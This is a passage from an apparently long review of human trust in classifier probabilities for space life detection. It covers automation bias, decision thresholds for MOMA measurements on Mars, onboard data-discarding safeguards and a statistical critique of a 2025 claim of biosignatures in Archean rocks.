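A chemist who moves from 70 to 78 percent after seeing a classifier's 87 percent has given the classifier a weight of 8/17, or 0.47. That number alone doesn't show whether the chemist trusted the classifier too much, because the ideal weight depends on the classifier's evidence. The ideal weight was 1.4, giving an answer of 94 percent, if that evidence was independent of the chemist's, and zero if it was worthless.

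Agarwal and colleagues instead say that a person shows automation bias when they give the AI system's evidence more weight than their own, and automation neglect when they give it less. On average, the radiologists showed neglect, though individuals varied widely.

Cases with known answers allow a more direct measure of over-trust and under-trust. A person shows over-trust by switching from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one, and under-trust by starting with a wrong answer and rejecting the classifier's right one. Both measures require a record of the person's first answer.

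*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports how AI advice changed people's estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The advice corrected 29 wrong estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

Time pressure seemed to make the bad switches worse. Among the overturned estimates, the weight on the AI system's advice rose from 0.58 to 0.65, and the average error grew from 19 to 28 percentage points. These differences are uncertain because there were only 38 cases. The companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), looked at all 560 estimates made with AI advice and found a smaller but statistically significant rise in the weight, from 0.49 to 0.55. The participants' confidence hardly changed, so they may not have noticed that they were relying on the advice more.

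Very high percentages could also cause over-trust, even in people who normally give the advice too little weight. If a chemist used the radiologists' weights, a classifier output of 99 percent would raise the chemist's estimate from 70 to 87 percent. If the classifier was overconfident and its output should have been 87 percent, the corrected output would have raised the estimate to only 78 percent. These figures are extrapolations, because the radiologists saw few probabilities that high. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying an AI system's confidence made no significant difference on average, but their analysis combined well-calibrated and badly calibrated systems.

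The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers, but the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations did not reduce over-trust and sometimes increased it.

People may not prefer a more elaborate explanation. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) showed 196 online volunteers accuracy percentages either alone or with a map of where a classifier was uncertain. The two groups reported similar satisfaction and trust. The volunteers were choosing software for an imaginary company and answering questionnaires, so the study doesn't show whether the map would have improved their decisions.

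### Evidence from scientists

Most of these experiments involved doctors or members of the public. There doesn't seem to be a comparable experiment in which mission scientists or planetary geologists combined their own readings with a classifier's probabilities. Radiologists also have advantages that Mars chemists lack, such as thousands of earlier cases and colleagues who have seen the same disease.

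*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses a classifier that found 2,487 new trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. The paper argues that scientists can trust such a classifier without understanding its inner workings, provided they can check its training data and results independently. Of the confirmed trails, 670 matched known objects, mostly in the main asteroid belt. Such a match is stronger evidence than a scientist's agreement with the classifier, because it doesn't depend on the same image.

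In *MAASAI* (2026), astronomers scored an AI system's answers to astronomy questions. Their scores were often within one point of each other, but agreement was generally low after allowing for chance. Similarly, if the chemist on shift gives a probability of 70 percent, another chemist might have given a different one.

*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey of 11 researchers at a conservation monitoring centre about AI models for satellite data. Of the ten who said what would matter most for trusting the results in a publication or policy recommendation, five chose a clear display of where the model was confident and where it was uncertain, three chose high accuracy on standard tests, and only one chose an explanation of the model's reasoning. To check results, ten of the 11 compared them by eye with detailed images,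 and nine used field data. One researcher worried that such an easy process might bypass "sufficient checks with experts, data, and stakeholders".

Mars scientists can't collect field data on request, so they may want the uncertainty display even more. But the preferences of 11 people at one centre are weak evidence about another field, and a display that people want may not improve their decisions.

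### A procedure for a 24-hour decision

The MOMA team's deadline rules out anything slow. The procedure below has four steps, and no experiment has tested them together.

Before seeing the classifier's output, each chemist writes down the most likely class, its probability, the peaks that support it and the base rate they assumed. The team needs these details to combine the chemist's judgement with the classifier's output correctly, and it can't recover them once the chemist has seen that output.

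The case for this step is mainly logical. In one part of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read 50 cases first without the AI system and then with it. They found no sign that the order affected accuracy, and the radiologists misused the AI system's probabilities even after recording their own readings. The early record is therefore most useful if the team feeds it into a weighted rule instead of asking the chemists to adjust their own figures.

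The radiologists averaged just under three minutes per patient, but an unfamiliar mass spectrum would take longer. A laser run also produces too many spectra for the chemists to read them all. At five minutes per spectrum, three chemists working in parallel could each read the same ten in 50 minutes. If the classifier chose all ten, the chemists would know that it had found something, so the team should mix in some random spectra.

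**Disagreement is a reason to look again.** Suppose there are two possible classes, and a chemist is right about 80 percent of spectra and a classifier about 87 percent. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 28 percent of spectra, and when they agree, they are right 96 percent of the time. If the chemist is also wrong on every spectrum the classifier gets wrong, they disagree on only 7 percent, and when they agree, they are right 86 percent of the time.

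Steyvers and colleagues found many images that were hard for people and easy for networks, or the reverse, so reviewing disagreements should catch some errors. The team should start with the peaks that the chemist and the classifier each relied on. Another chemist who has seen neither answer could also read the spectrum. This might take an hour for three spectra. If the disagreement remains, the team should report both figures rather than an average, which would hide the conflict.

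A few cases where the chemist and the classifier agree are also worth rechecking, because a contaminant could mislead both. The team could choose those where an error would matter most, such as a spectrum that might justify using up an oven.

The team can add spectra of known samples to the chemists' queue without identifying them. Some should be spectra that the classifier gets wrong, because the team can't detect over-trust in the classifier from cases it gets right.

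Astronomers already use similar checks. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (2026), a general-purpose AI model sorted 43,677 candidates and recognised 55 of 57 known dwarf galaxies. Its totals matched volunteers' votes well, but it was poorly calibrated on individual ambiguous candidates, so a good score on known cases can hide problems with harder ones. In *The impact of human expert visual inspection* (2023), people judged some of the same gravitational-lens candidates twice, to test whether their answers were consistent. The MOMA team could check its chemists in a similar way by showing them some spectra twice.

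Most testing with planted spectra belongs in rehearsals before landing. Even 20 planted spectra give only a rough estimate. If chemists followed the classifier's wrong advice on 6 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. A real 24-hour decision would leave time for only one or two, which might keep people alert but would measure very little. Someone outside the reading group must keep a list of the planted spectra and remove them before the team makes its decision. Chemists may also recognise a laboratory spectrum by its background signal, so the team should test whether they can tell planted spectra from real ones.

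For each spectrum, the team should log the chemist's first reading, the classifier's probability, the combined figure, the team's decision and any later evidence about the correct answer. This takes only a few minutes per spectrum if the software fills in most of it. With enough cases where the correct answer is known, the team can calculate the weights for the combining rule and check whether each chemist is right more often when more confident.

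Such a log may also show who benefits from the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI help. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much they gained.

On Mars, the log will be biased because the team will usually run follow-up tests only on samples that look promising. It will discover some false positives but few of the phospholipids it missed. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals, where doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Testing a few unpromising samples at random would help, but each oven test would leave one fewer oven for promising samples. The team will probably have to calculate its weights from laboratory rehearsals and use the Martian results to check whether those weights still apply.

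## Choosing the next measurement on the strength of a probability

Once a team has a probability it can defend, it must still decide whether to make another measurement of the sample. In an earlier example, correcting for a base rate of 2 percent reduced a stated probability of 0.87 for phospholipids to 0.12. A probability that low may still justify another measurement, depending on how serious each possible mistake would be.

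### The threshold for acting

If the team follows up a sample that contains no phospholipids, it pays the cost of a false alarm, $F$. If it ignores a sample that does contain them, it pays the cost of a miss, $M$. When the probability of phospholipids is $p$, following up has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and ignoring the sample has an expected cost of $pM$. Following up is therefore the better choice when

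$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a repeat measurement costs 1 unit and a missed discovery costs 20. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent, so the team should measure the 12 percent sample again. (This counts the repeat as a cost only when it finds nothing. Counting it every time gives a threshold of 1/20, which is practically the same.)

NASA's Image Atlas used a threshold of 0.9 for displaying labels. As a threshold for acting, 0.9 is right only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. That may suit a search page, where a wrong picture annoys people and a missing one usually goes unnoticed. A MOMA team that waited for 0.9 before repeating a laser measurement would skip many samples worth measuring again.

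Nobody can put a number on how bad it would be to miss evidence of life, but a team can work out what its decisions imply. If it skips the 12 percent sample, it is treating a miss as less than about seven times as bad as a wasted repeat. Scientists who think that ratio is far too low should lower their threshold.

Small probabilities also matter when the threshold is low, although the usual calibration tests check only the top choice. A team using a 5 percent threshold would need to see the full list of classes, but the MOMA screen shows only the predicted category and sample.

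### MOMA's options after the first spectrum

Da Poian and colleagues (2022) list several steps the MOMA team can take after the first laser run. The team can move the laser to another spot, which may help if the organic material is patchy. It can use a technique called SWIFT to fill the ion trap with only the ions of interest, so that a faint peak stands out better from the noise. It can also break up chosen ions with tandem mass spectrometry. Two other options use more of the mission's resources. The team can use up one of the 32 ovens, or give up on the sample and wait for the drill to deliver another.

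The laser options mainly take time. Using an oven means losing whatever the mission could have learned by saving it for a later sample, and that loss changes as the mission goes on. If the team expects 100 candidate samples and has 32 ovens, it should set the threshold high enough that only about a third qualify. Near the end of the mission, saving an oven has almost no value, so the threshold should fall.

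PIXL, an instrument on the Perseverance rover, scans a small patch of rock overnight, recording an X-ray spectrum for ten seconds at each of several thousand points. If a spectrum matches one of the rules that scientists have uploaded, PIXL measures that point for another 30 seconds, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio. It usually has enough extra time to do this for 45 points per scan.

*Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Martian day 865, PIXL used up all 45 extra measurements about halfway through its scan, mostly on phosphates. The zirconium rule would have selected three zirconium-rich points later in the scan, but PIXL had no extra measurements left. The same thing could easily have happened in other scans, because 10 of the 12 scans with that set of rules used up their allowance. Reserving some of the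 measurements for the second half of the scan, or limiting how many each mineral can use, would reduce the risk.

### What another measurement is worth

A measurement is worth making only if its result could change what the team does next. The value of information is how much the result lowers the expected loss from the decision, not counting the resources the measurement uses.

The 12 percent sample serves again as an example, with invented losses of 1 for a further laser measurement, 4 for an oven run and 20 for a missed discovery. If an oven run always reveals phospholipids when they are present, it is worthwhile when their probability is above 4/20, or 20 percent. At 12 percent the team should leave the sample, because the expected loss from doing so is 0.12 × 20, or 2.40, compared with 4 for an oven run.

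Now suppose the team breaks up an ion first. As in the earlier example, this test is positive for 90 percent of samples with phospholipids and 1 percent of those without. Out of 1,000 such samples, 120 contain phospholipids. The test is positive for 108 of these and about 9 of the others, so the team uses about 117 ovens and misses 12 discoveries. Excluding the test itself, the total cost is about 710, or 0.71 per sample. The test reduces the expected cost by 1.69 per sample, which is more than the 1 it costs.

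The table compares it with other possible tests, all with invented error rates and a cost of 1:

| Measurement | Positive if present | Positive if absent | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the ion | 90% | 1% | 1.69 |
| Breaking up the ion, if lookalikes often pass | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Moving the laser spot | 60% | 10% | 0.80 |
| A perfect test | 100% | 0% | 1.92 |

In the second row, the test is useless because the team would leave the sample whatever the result. Even a positive result raises the probability to only 19.7 percent, just below the 20 percent needed for an oven.

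Moving the laser spot isn't worthwhile either, even though 12 percent is well above the 5 percent threshold. The threshold applies only if the repeat measurement would settle the question. A repeat at a new spot would miss 40 percent of the phospholipids, and the team would still have to decide about the oven.

With these figures, breaking up the ion is worthwhile only if the starting probability is between about 7 and 53 percent. Above that range, the team should skip this test and use the oven, unless it needs the test to support a published claim.

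A single probability also doesn't show why a result was unclear. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science in Space*, argue that classification confidence isn't enough to choose the next step. The spectrum may be uninformative, the sample may have an unexpected composition, or someone may have prepared it badly or chosen the wrong settings. If the settings were wrong, repeating the measurement with them wouldn't help. They also point out that another reading may take few resources, while another preparation step can permanently alter the sample.

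### Planning a whole sequence of tests

When a mission has several instruments and a limited sample, the best next test depends on which tests could follow it. Kim, Warner and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Science Operations in Deep Space Missions Using Offline Belief State Planning*, studied this problem for the Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus, which sprays water from a buried ocean into space. Of the mission's six life-detection instruments, the microscope uses 1 percent of the sample chamber's capacity and the nanopore sequencer uses 89 percent.

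Their program estimates the probability that the sample contains life and updates it after every measurement. At each step it can run an instrument, collect more material, or declare that the sample does or doesn't contain life. The researchers calculated in advance a table of the best action for each combination of probability and sample volume, so engineers could inspect the whole table before launch.

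Simulations compared the program with the mission's existing plan, which fills the chamber, runs all six instruments in order and reports life only at a probability of 0.9 or higher. When material collected slowly, the existing plan missed life in 72 percent of the samples that had it and reported life in 69 percent of those that didn't. Both rates are worse than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin, so they may include runs that ended without a verdict. The program's best version had error rates of about 32 percent. When material collected quickly, the error rates were 42 and 43 percent for the existing plan and 13 and 19 percent for the program.

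The version with the fewest errors often reached a conclusion after using only a few instruments, even when plenty of material remained. A more cautious version gathered more evidence, as a science team would probably prefer, but had error rates of 59 percent when material was scarce. Both versions treated a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which is hard to defend in a search for life. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the program would need a separate penalty for each error to trade one against the other.

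The simulation also generated samples from nearly the same probabilities that the program used to interpret them. The probabilities it assigned were therefore close to calibrated by design, and results on Enceladus would probably be worse.

### AEGIS on Curiosity

Software on Mars already chooses some measurements without waiting for a decision from Earth. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) finds rocks in a picture from Curiosity's cameras, ranks them by features that scientists have specified, and points the ChemCam instrument at the highest-ranked one. ChemCam then vaporises a little of the rock with a laser to identify the elements in it. AEGIS is most useful just after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new surroundings.

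Curiosity used AEGIS 54 times between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017, according to *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports that AEGIS selected the most desired type of material more than 93 percent of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with about 24 percent expected without intelligent targeting. Every observation produced usable chemical data. Perseverance has used AEGIS with its own laser instrument since 2022.

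The 93 percent figure measures how often AEGIS found what scientists had asked for. As Wang and colleagues note, it isn't a rate of discovery. An unusual rock that didn't fit the scientists' criteria could have ranked low every time without affecting the score.

Mistakes by AEGIS do little harm. It mostly runs when the rover would otherwise be idle, so a false alarm wastes a few laser shots. The scientists still receive the pictures and can aim the laser at a different rock if the rover hasn't moved on. It therefore makes sense for the rover to measure something even when the choice is uncertain.

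### Plans for Titan and the ocean worlds

Missions farther from Earth will have more need for automated decisions. A radio signal takes up to 25 minutes to reach Mars and up to 80 minutes to reach Saturn, and a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might survive less than 30 days. Dragonfly, a rotorcraft bound for Saturn's moon Titan, will carry a mass spectrometer similar to MOMA. Da Poian and colleagues expect Dragonfly and ocean-world missions to need much more autonomy than the Mars rovers, including programs that decide whether to store data, send it or collect more.

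Wang and colleagues describe machine learning for Dragonfly's spectrometer as prospective. They add that a program that helps scientists interpret spectra, as MOMA's does, would need separate testing before it could control an instrument.

One long-term idea from the MOMA team is for an instrument to adjust its settings based on what scientists did when they saw similar spectra. This could work well for familiar samples, but an unfamiliar one has no precedent, so the instrument would also need a novelty detector and a safe default, such as saving the full spectrum and waiting for instructions.

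A gap in a program's knowledge can lead to repeated mistakes. In a field test on Earth, a rover called Zoë kept finding the clay mineral kaolinite, which can form in soil or through hot water. The table it used to interpret minerals left out the soil explanation, so throughout its first field season the rover wrongly attributed the kaolinite to hot water. Wang and colleagues report the researchers' view that one more round of review by scientists would have exposed the mistake.

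### When an instrument discards data

Scientists can find and correct a wrong label only if the spectrum reaches Earth. Errors on spectra that the instrument deletes will be missing from the mission's records, so those records will make the classifier look better than it is.

Some instruments collect far more data than they can send. The Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor, a prototype from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), looks for microbes in water with three microscopes and three chemical instruments. One minute of video from one of its microscopes would fill the data allowance of the Orbilander's surface mission. In *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures*, Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues (2023) estimate that convincing evidence of life could require more than 10,000 times as much raw data as a spacecraft can transmit.

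Small satellites already sort their data in orbit. ESA's PhiSat-1 carried a network called CloudScout that discarded very cloudy images and was required to wrongly reject fewer than 1 percent. That standard is reasonable for a satellite that can photograph the same place again, but a Mars rover cannot repeat a measurement on a sample after dumping it and driving away.

*Data downlink prioritization using image classification on-board a 6U CubeSat* (2024) describes a classifier with five classes: blurry, corrupt, missing data, noisy and priority. The satellite can then send, retake or discard each image. No class is meant for good images of something strange, so the classifier could label such an image "corrupt".

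Suppose sending a spectrum counts as a loss of 0.01 units and missing a discovery still counts as a loss of 20. Under the threshold formula, the instrument should then delete a spectrum only if its probability is below about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. To show that the miss rate was probably below that level, a laboratory would need around 6,000 independent rejected samples with no missed discoveries, about 20 times the number of samples in MOMA's collection. A classifier's probabilities are a reasonable basis for choosing what to send first, but a weak one for deleting anything permanently.

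Few developers of onboard systems seem to be working on this problem. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (Léonard, Stober and Schulz, 2026) reviews 68 experiments that ran machine learning on reconfigurable chips suited to satellites and drones. Only one study estimated the uncertainty of its predictions, and only one used tools to explain them. The review covers only one kind of chip, and many of the experiments were for drones, so practice on planetary missions may be better.

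### Safeguards against silent errors

The simplest safeguard is to send a random sample of whatever the instrument rejects. This catches common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 10 of 10,000 rejected spectra contain something important, a random sample of 300 has a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them. If scientists find nothing in those 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, which would mean losing 100 important spectra.

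The sample is more likely to include the classifier's mistakes if the instrument sends a larger share of the doubtful cases. It might send one in ten of the spectra just below the threshold and one in a hundred of the rest. When scientists estimate the error rate, they count each mistake in the first group as ten and each in the second as a hundred. The second group has to stay in the sample because a classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a spectrum is unlike any in its training data.

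For the same reason, an instrument should also save some raw data when the classifier is confident. *Space AI* (2025) recommends that onboard systems keep raw data, request more observations or switch to a cautious mode when uncertainty is high. This is sensible for borderline cases, but it wouldn't trigger any of these steps for an unfamiliar mineral that the classifier labelled with a probability of 0.999.

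Wronkiewicz and colleagues' software has other safeguards. It sends selected raw data along with its summaries and keeps low-priority observations on board in case scientists want them later. Scientists can request any observation, and their requests go to the front of the queue. The software can also select the observations that differ most from those already sent, which might catch something the main ranking missed. Estimating how often the software is wrong still requires a random sample, because these observations are chosen for being unusual.

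*AI in Space for Scientific Missions* (2024) suggests overwriting low-priority data when onboard storage fills up. Even then, the spacecraft could keep a shortened version of each spectrum, along with the classifier's output and the reason for its decision.

PIXL keeps every ten-second spectrum, so the team can run the same software on Earth and reproduce the instrument's choices exactly. The team needed to do this because PIXL reports that it took a longer measurement but not which rule caused it. The team also found that an earlier zirconium rule had been responding to noise and tested a corrected version on old data before relying on it.

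Another safeguard is staged authority, or giving the software control one step at a time. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that operators let AEGIS carry out more and more of the steps towards a measurement before they allowed it to fire the laser. JPL also introduced Perseverance's scheduling software gradually. By December 2025 that software had run the rover for more than 700 Martian days (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*). It plans activities rather than classifying samples, so its success is evidence for the gradual approach but not for any classifier.

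A classifier meant to discard data could start by only marking what it would delete, while the spacecraft sends as much of the marked data as it can. Scientists could then compare the classifier's choices with their own and check its probabilities against real data from the new world. If the results were good, the classifier could start to set the order of transmission and, much later, delete data to free up memory.

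### Readiness levels for trust

Space agencies rate hardware on a nine-step scale of Technology Readiness Levels, which runs from a basic idea to equipment proven in flight. In 2022, Da Poian and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI, called Trust Readiness Levels. A program would move up by passing tests under increasingly realistic conditions: on flight-like hardware, from start to finish without help, within time limits and on "true unknown data". The levels would depend on the destination and the type of instrument. The team was still developing the scale and did not define the individual levels.

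The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels are more complete. Hobbs and colleagues developed them in a working group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. They consist of two nine-level scales, one of which rates how mature the system is. At level 6 the system has passed tests with normal and abnormal inputs, at level 8 stress tests for plausible abnormal situations, and at level 9 it has succeeded on several missions.

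The other scale rates how far people trust the system. It starts with the designer, moves on to testers and operators, and ends with acceptance by the whole community of operators. Several levels require people to see the system work in conditions likely to cause errors.

Neither proposal requires testing whether stated probabilities are calibrated. Hobbs and colleagues use "trust calibration" to mean matching people's trust to the system's reliability. A classifier that always gave a probability of 99 percent and was right 90 percent of the time could pass every level if operators found its performance acceptable and understandable.

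The MOMA team's proposal is stronger on unfamiliar samples because it includes tests on unknown data, although Da Poian and colleagues admit that making these tests realistic will be difficult. The abnormal inputs at level 6 of the other scale only have to represent "expected conditions of use", which would not include an unknown Martian mineral. A life-detection program built for a single mission also couldn't reach level 9, which requires success on several missions.

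A mission could add the missing tests to either scale. Before giving a classifier more authority, the team would draw a reliability diagram for the range of probabilities where it will act, which may be around 5 percent rather than 90. The team would also leave whole categories of samples out of training and count how many of those samples the classifier would have discarded. The pass mark should depend on how much harm an error could do. *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* (Amini, Ono and colleagues, 2022) similarly relates the trust a system needs to how critical it is to the mission. Software that picks an extra rock for a laser could pass with a few wrong choices, while software that deletes spectra should pass only if it keeps nearly all of the unfamiliar ones in testing.

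## Judging a discovery claim that rests on a classifier

Once a measurement reaches Earth, scientists may want to announce a discovery based on a classifier's answer. No space mission seems to have done this yet, but a group studying the early Earth has. In *Organic geochemical evidence for life in Archean rocks*, Wong, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report that organic matter in 3.33-billion-year-old rock from South Africa came from living things. Until then, scientists had found clearly biological molecules only in rocks up to about 1.6 billion years old. The paper gives error counts and many individual scores, so readers can check much of the argument with simple arithmetic.

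### Heating samples and sorting the fragments

Large biological molecules fall apart over billions of years, so the researchers looked for patterns in the pieces. They used acids to concentrate the organic matter in ancient rocks and meteorites. They then heated a speck of each sample, at most 100 micrograms, to 610 °C in little more than a second. This heating, called pyrolysis, breaks the molecules into smaller fragments. Helium carried the fragments through a gas chromatograph and into a mass spectrometer, a setup similar to MOMA's ovens.

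The instrument recorded the signal at 151 masses in each of 3,240 time steps, or 489,240 values per sample. The team dropped values that barely varied or were closely correlated with others, which left the 8,149 features that Gupta and Adami mention in their warning about life-detection classifiers. A random forest of 1,000 trees classified each sample. The paper reports the share of trees that voted for a class as the probability of that class.

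The method extends a study by Cleaves, Hystad and colleagues (2023), *A robust, agnostic molecular biosignature based on machine learning*, which distinguished biogenic from abiogenic samples with about 90 percent accuracy. Neither study had to identify any compound. Hystad, Cleaves and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Agnostic Molecular Biosignatures in Pyrolysis Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry Data*, reason that evolution selects molecules for what they do, so living things should contain a different mix of molecules than lifeless chemistry produces. Hystad, Cleaves and colleagues (2025) compare several kinds of classifier on such data, whereas Wong and colleagues used only random forests.

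Wong and colleagues analysed 406 samples and sorted 272 of them into nine groups of known origin:

| Group | Samples |
|---|---|
| Modern animals | 21 |
| Modern plants: roots, seeds, sap and other parts that don't photosynthesise | 40 |
| Modern plants: leaves | 36 |
| Rocks with fossils of photosynthetic microbes | 24 |
| Fossil wood, coal and oil shale | 49 |
| Fossil animals | 9 |
| Modern fungi | 16 |
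| Meteorites | 42 |
| Laboratory products | 35 |

Most of the remaining samples were ancient rocks whose organic matter had a less certain origin.

The team first trained a separate classifier for each of the 36 pairs of groups. Twenty-five were at least 90 percent accurate. Nine failed, all involving the fossil animals or the fungi, because a random forest tends to put members of a small group into a much larger one. The classifier for fossil animals and meteorites labeled eight of the nine fossil animals as meteorites.

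### Three models of biological origin

To separate biogenic from abiogenic material in general, the team combined groups into three larger models. All three used the same 77 abiogenic samples (the meteorites and laboratory products) but different biogenic ones:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biogenic samples | 97 modern plants and animals | 87 ancient samples, including coal and fossil wood | 89 ancient rocks, without coal or fossil wood |
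| Biogenic samples correct | 95 | 83 | 89 |
| Abiogenic samples correct | 76 | 69 | 59 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 93% | 89% |

These counts combine training and test samples. That would normally be a serious flaw, because a random forest labels nearly all of its own training samples correctly, but these forests made many errors on theirs. By default, the team's software scores each training sample using only the trees that didn't train on it, which probably explains the errors. The team also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on nine tenths of the samples, classifies the rest, and repeats this until every sample has been classified. The accuracies were similar, at 98.3, 92.7 and 91.6 percent.

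Model 1 has the best figures but is unreliable for old rocks. When the team tested it on 49 samples of coal, fossil wood and similar material, it classified 34 as abiogenic. These samples were out of distribution because all the biological material in its training set was fresh. Hystad and colleagues had already found in 2024 that such data fall into three clusters: abiogenic material, living matter, and biological matter altered by geology. Model 1's error counts don't reflect this problem. On its own samples, an "abiogenic" answer was 48 times more probable for abiogenic material than for biogenic material, so a reader who relied on the counts would wrongly treat that answer for a lump of coal as strong evidence of a non-biological origin.

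Model 2 includes altered material and classifies it much better. Most of its 12 mistakes were close votes, but three were not. It gave a biogenic score of 0.67 to the products of a formose reaction, which makes sugars from formaldehyde in the laboratory. It also gave high abiogenic scores to two ancient rocks, from Siberia and China, that geologists presume contain biological matter.

Model 3 identified every biogenic sample but misclassified 18 of the 77 abiogenic ones (eight meteorites and ten laboratory products). Five of these had biogenic scores above 0.60. Two were synthetic polymers that laboratories use as standards, and three were meteorites heated by impacts, including Tissint, which came from Mars. The collection contains very little Martian material, since 39 of its 42 meteorites are carbonaceous chondrites, a carbon-rich type from elsewhere in the solar system. The error on Tissint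 should worry a mission team.

### What a "biogenic" answer is worth

The error counts give a likelihood ratio for each model. Model 2 said "biogenic" for 83 of 87 biogenic samples (95.4 percent) and for 8 of 77 abiogenic ones (10.4 percent), so its ratio is 0.954/0.104, or about 9. Model 3's ratio is 1.00/0.234, or about 4. The probability that a sample is biogenic then depends on the base rate:

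| Share of such samples that are biogenic | After "biogenic" from Model 2 | After "biogenic" from Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50 percent | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10 percent | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 1 percent | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

For old rocks on Earth, the top row is probably the most realistic. Wong and colleagues believe that most, if not all, of their uncertain rocks contain biological matter. *Community Report From the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (Meadows, Graham and colleagues, 2022) describes proven cases of abiogenic organic matter in Earth's rocks as sparse. A "biogenic" result from Model 2 therefore raises a probability that was already around 0.9. For a Martian rock, nobody knows the base rate, and researchers have long disagreed about what prior to assign to life. If the base rate were 1 in 1,000, the same result would leave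 the probability below 1 percent.

Model 2's ratio is probably also too high for the oldest rocks. Among samples with reliable ages, the model classified 93 percent of those younger than about 540 million years as biogenic, compared with 73 percent of those between that age and 2.5 billion years and only 47 percent (21 of 45) of older ones. If all 45 of the oldest samples are biogenic, the hit rate for rocks of that age is 0.47 rather than 0.95, and the ratio is about 4.5 even if the false positive rate stays at 10 percent.

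Wong and colleagues suggest that the decline reflects damage to the molecules, but they can't rule out that older rocks contain more abiogenic material. In Scientific American's *AI Uncovers Oldest-Ever Molecular Evidence of Photosynthesis*, Linda Kah, a geochemist at the University of Tennessee who wasn't involved in the work, raises the same two possibilities. The announcement by Carnegie Science, where much of the team works, emphasised "over 90 percent accuracy". That figure applies to samples of known origin, most much younger than the rocks in the headline.

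### The rule that selected eleven samples

Wong and colleagues base their final claim on Models 2 and 3 together, proposing that an uncertain rock is likely to be biogenic if it scores at least 0.60 in both. Of the 42 uncertain rocks that Model 3 classified, 11 passed, including two samples of the 3.33-billion-year-old Josefsdal Chert. The two samples scored 0.68 and 0.65 in Model 2, and 0.77 and 0.74 in Model 3.

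These scores are vote shares, not calibrated probabilities. On the samples of known origin, they understated how often the models were correct. Of the 71 samples that Model 2 scored above 0.60, 70 were biogenic. In Model 3, about 70 of 75 were. About half the samples in each model were biogenic, and a high score would be correct less often if biogenic samples were rarer.

Agreement between two models is not necessarily independent confirmation. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025), in *Life on the Edge*, point out that a second sign of life adds less the more it resembles the first. Models 2 and 3 apply the same method to the same measurement of each rock, and they were trained on the same 77 abiogenic samples. If their errors were independent, two plain "biogenic" answers would have a likelihood ratio of about 39. If Model 3 also misclassified every abiogenic sample that Model 2 misclassified,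 its agreement would add nothing, and the ratio would stay at about 9.

None of the 77 abiogenic samples passed the combined rule. That result is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 4 percent, assuming the samples are independent. But six of the laboratory products came from formose reactions, and nearly all the meteorites are of one type. If the collection is equivalent to about 20 independent samples, the limit rises to 14 percent.

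The perfect record also depends on a single sample. Of the 77 samples, only the formose product that scored 0.67 exceeded 0.60 in Model 2, so only it could have broken the rule. It happened to score lower in Model 3. The team already had these samples' scores when it tested the rule on them, so a fresh set of abiogenic samples would be a fairer test.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the hit rate. If all 42 uncertain rocks are biogenic, the rule found only 26 percent of them. With a false positive rate of 4 percent, its likelihood ratio would be about 7. The true ratio may be much higher, but we can't tell from the published counts.

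The choice of 0.60 affects the headline:

| Minimum score in both models | Samples selected | Oldest rock selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11 | Josefsdal Chert, 3.33 billion years (two samples) |
| 0.65 | 7 | Josefsdal Chert, 3.33 billion years (one sample) |
| 0.70 | 5 | Gamohaan Formation, 2.52 billion years |

Wong and colleagues use 0.60 as the threshold for a reliable score throughout the paper, so they probably didn't choose it to include the Josefsdal Chert. But they don't say they set it before seeing the results, and they plan to look for better thresholds.

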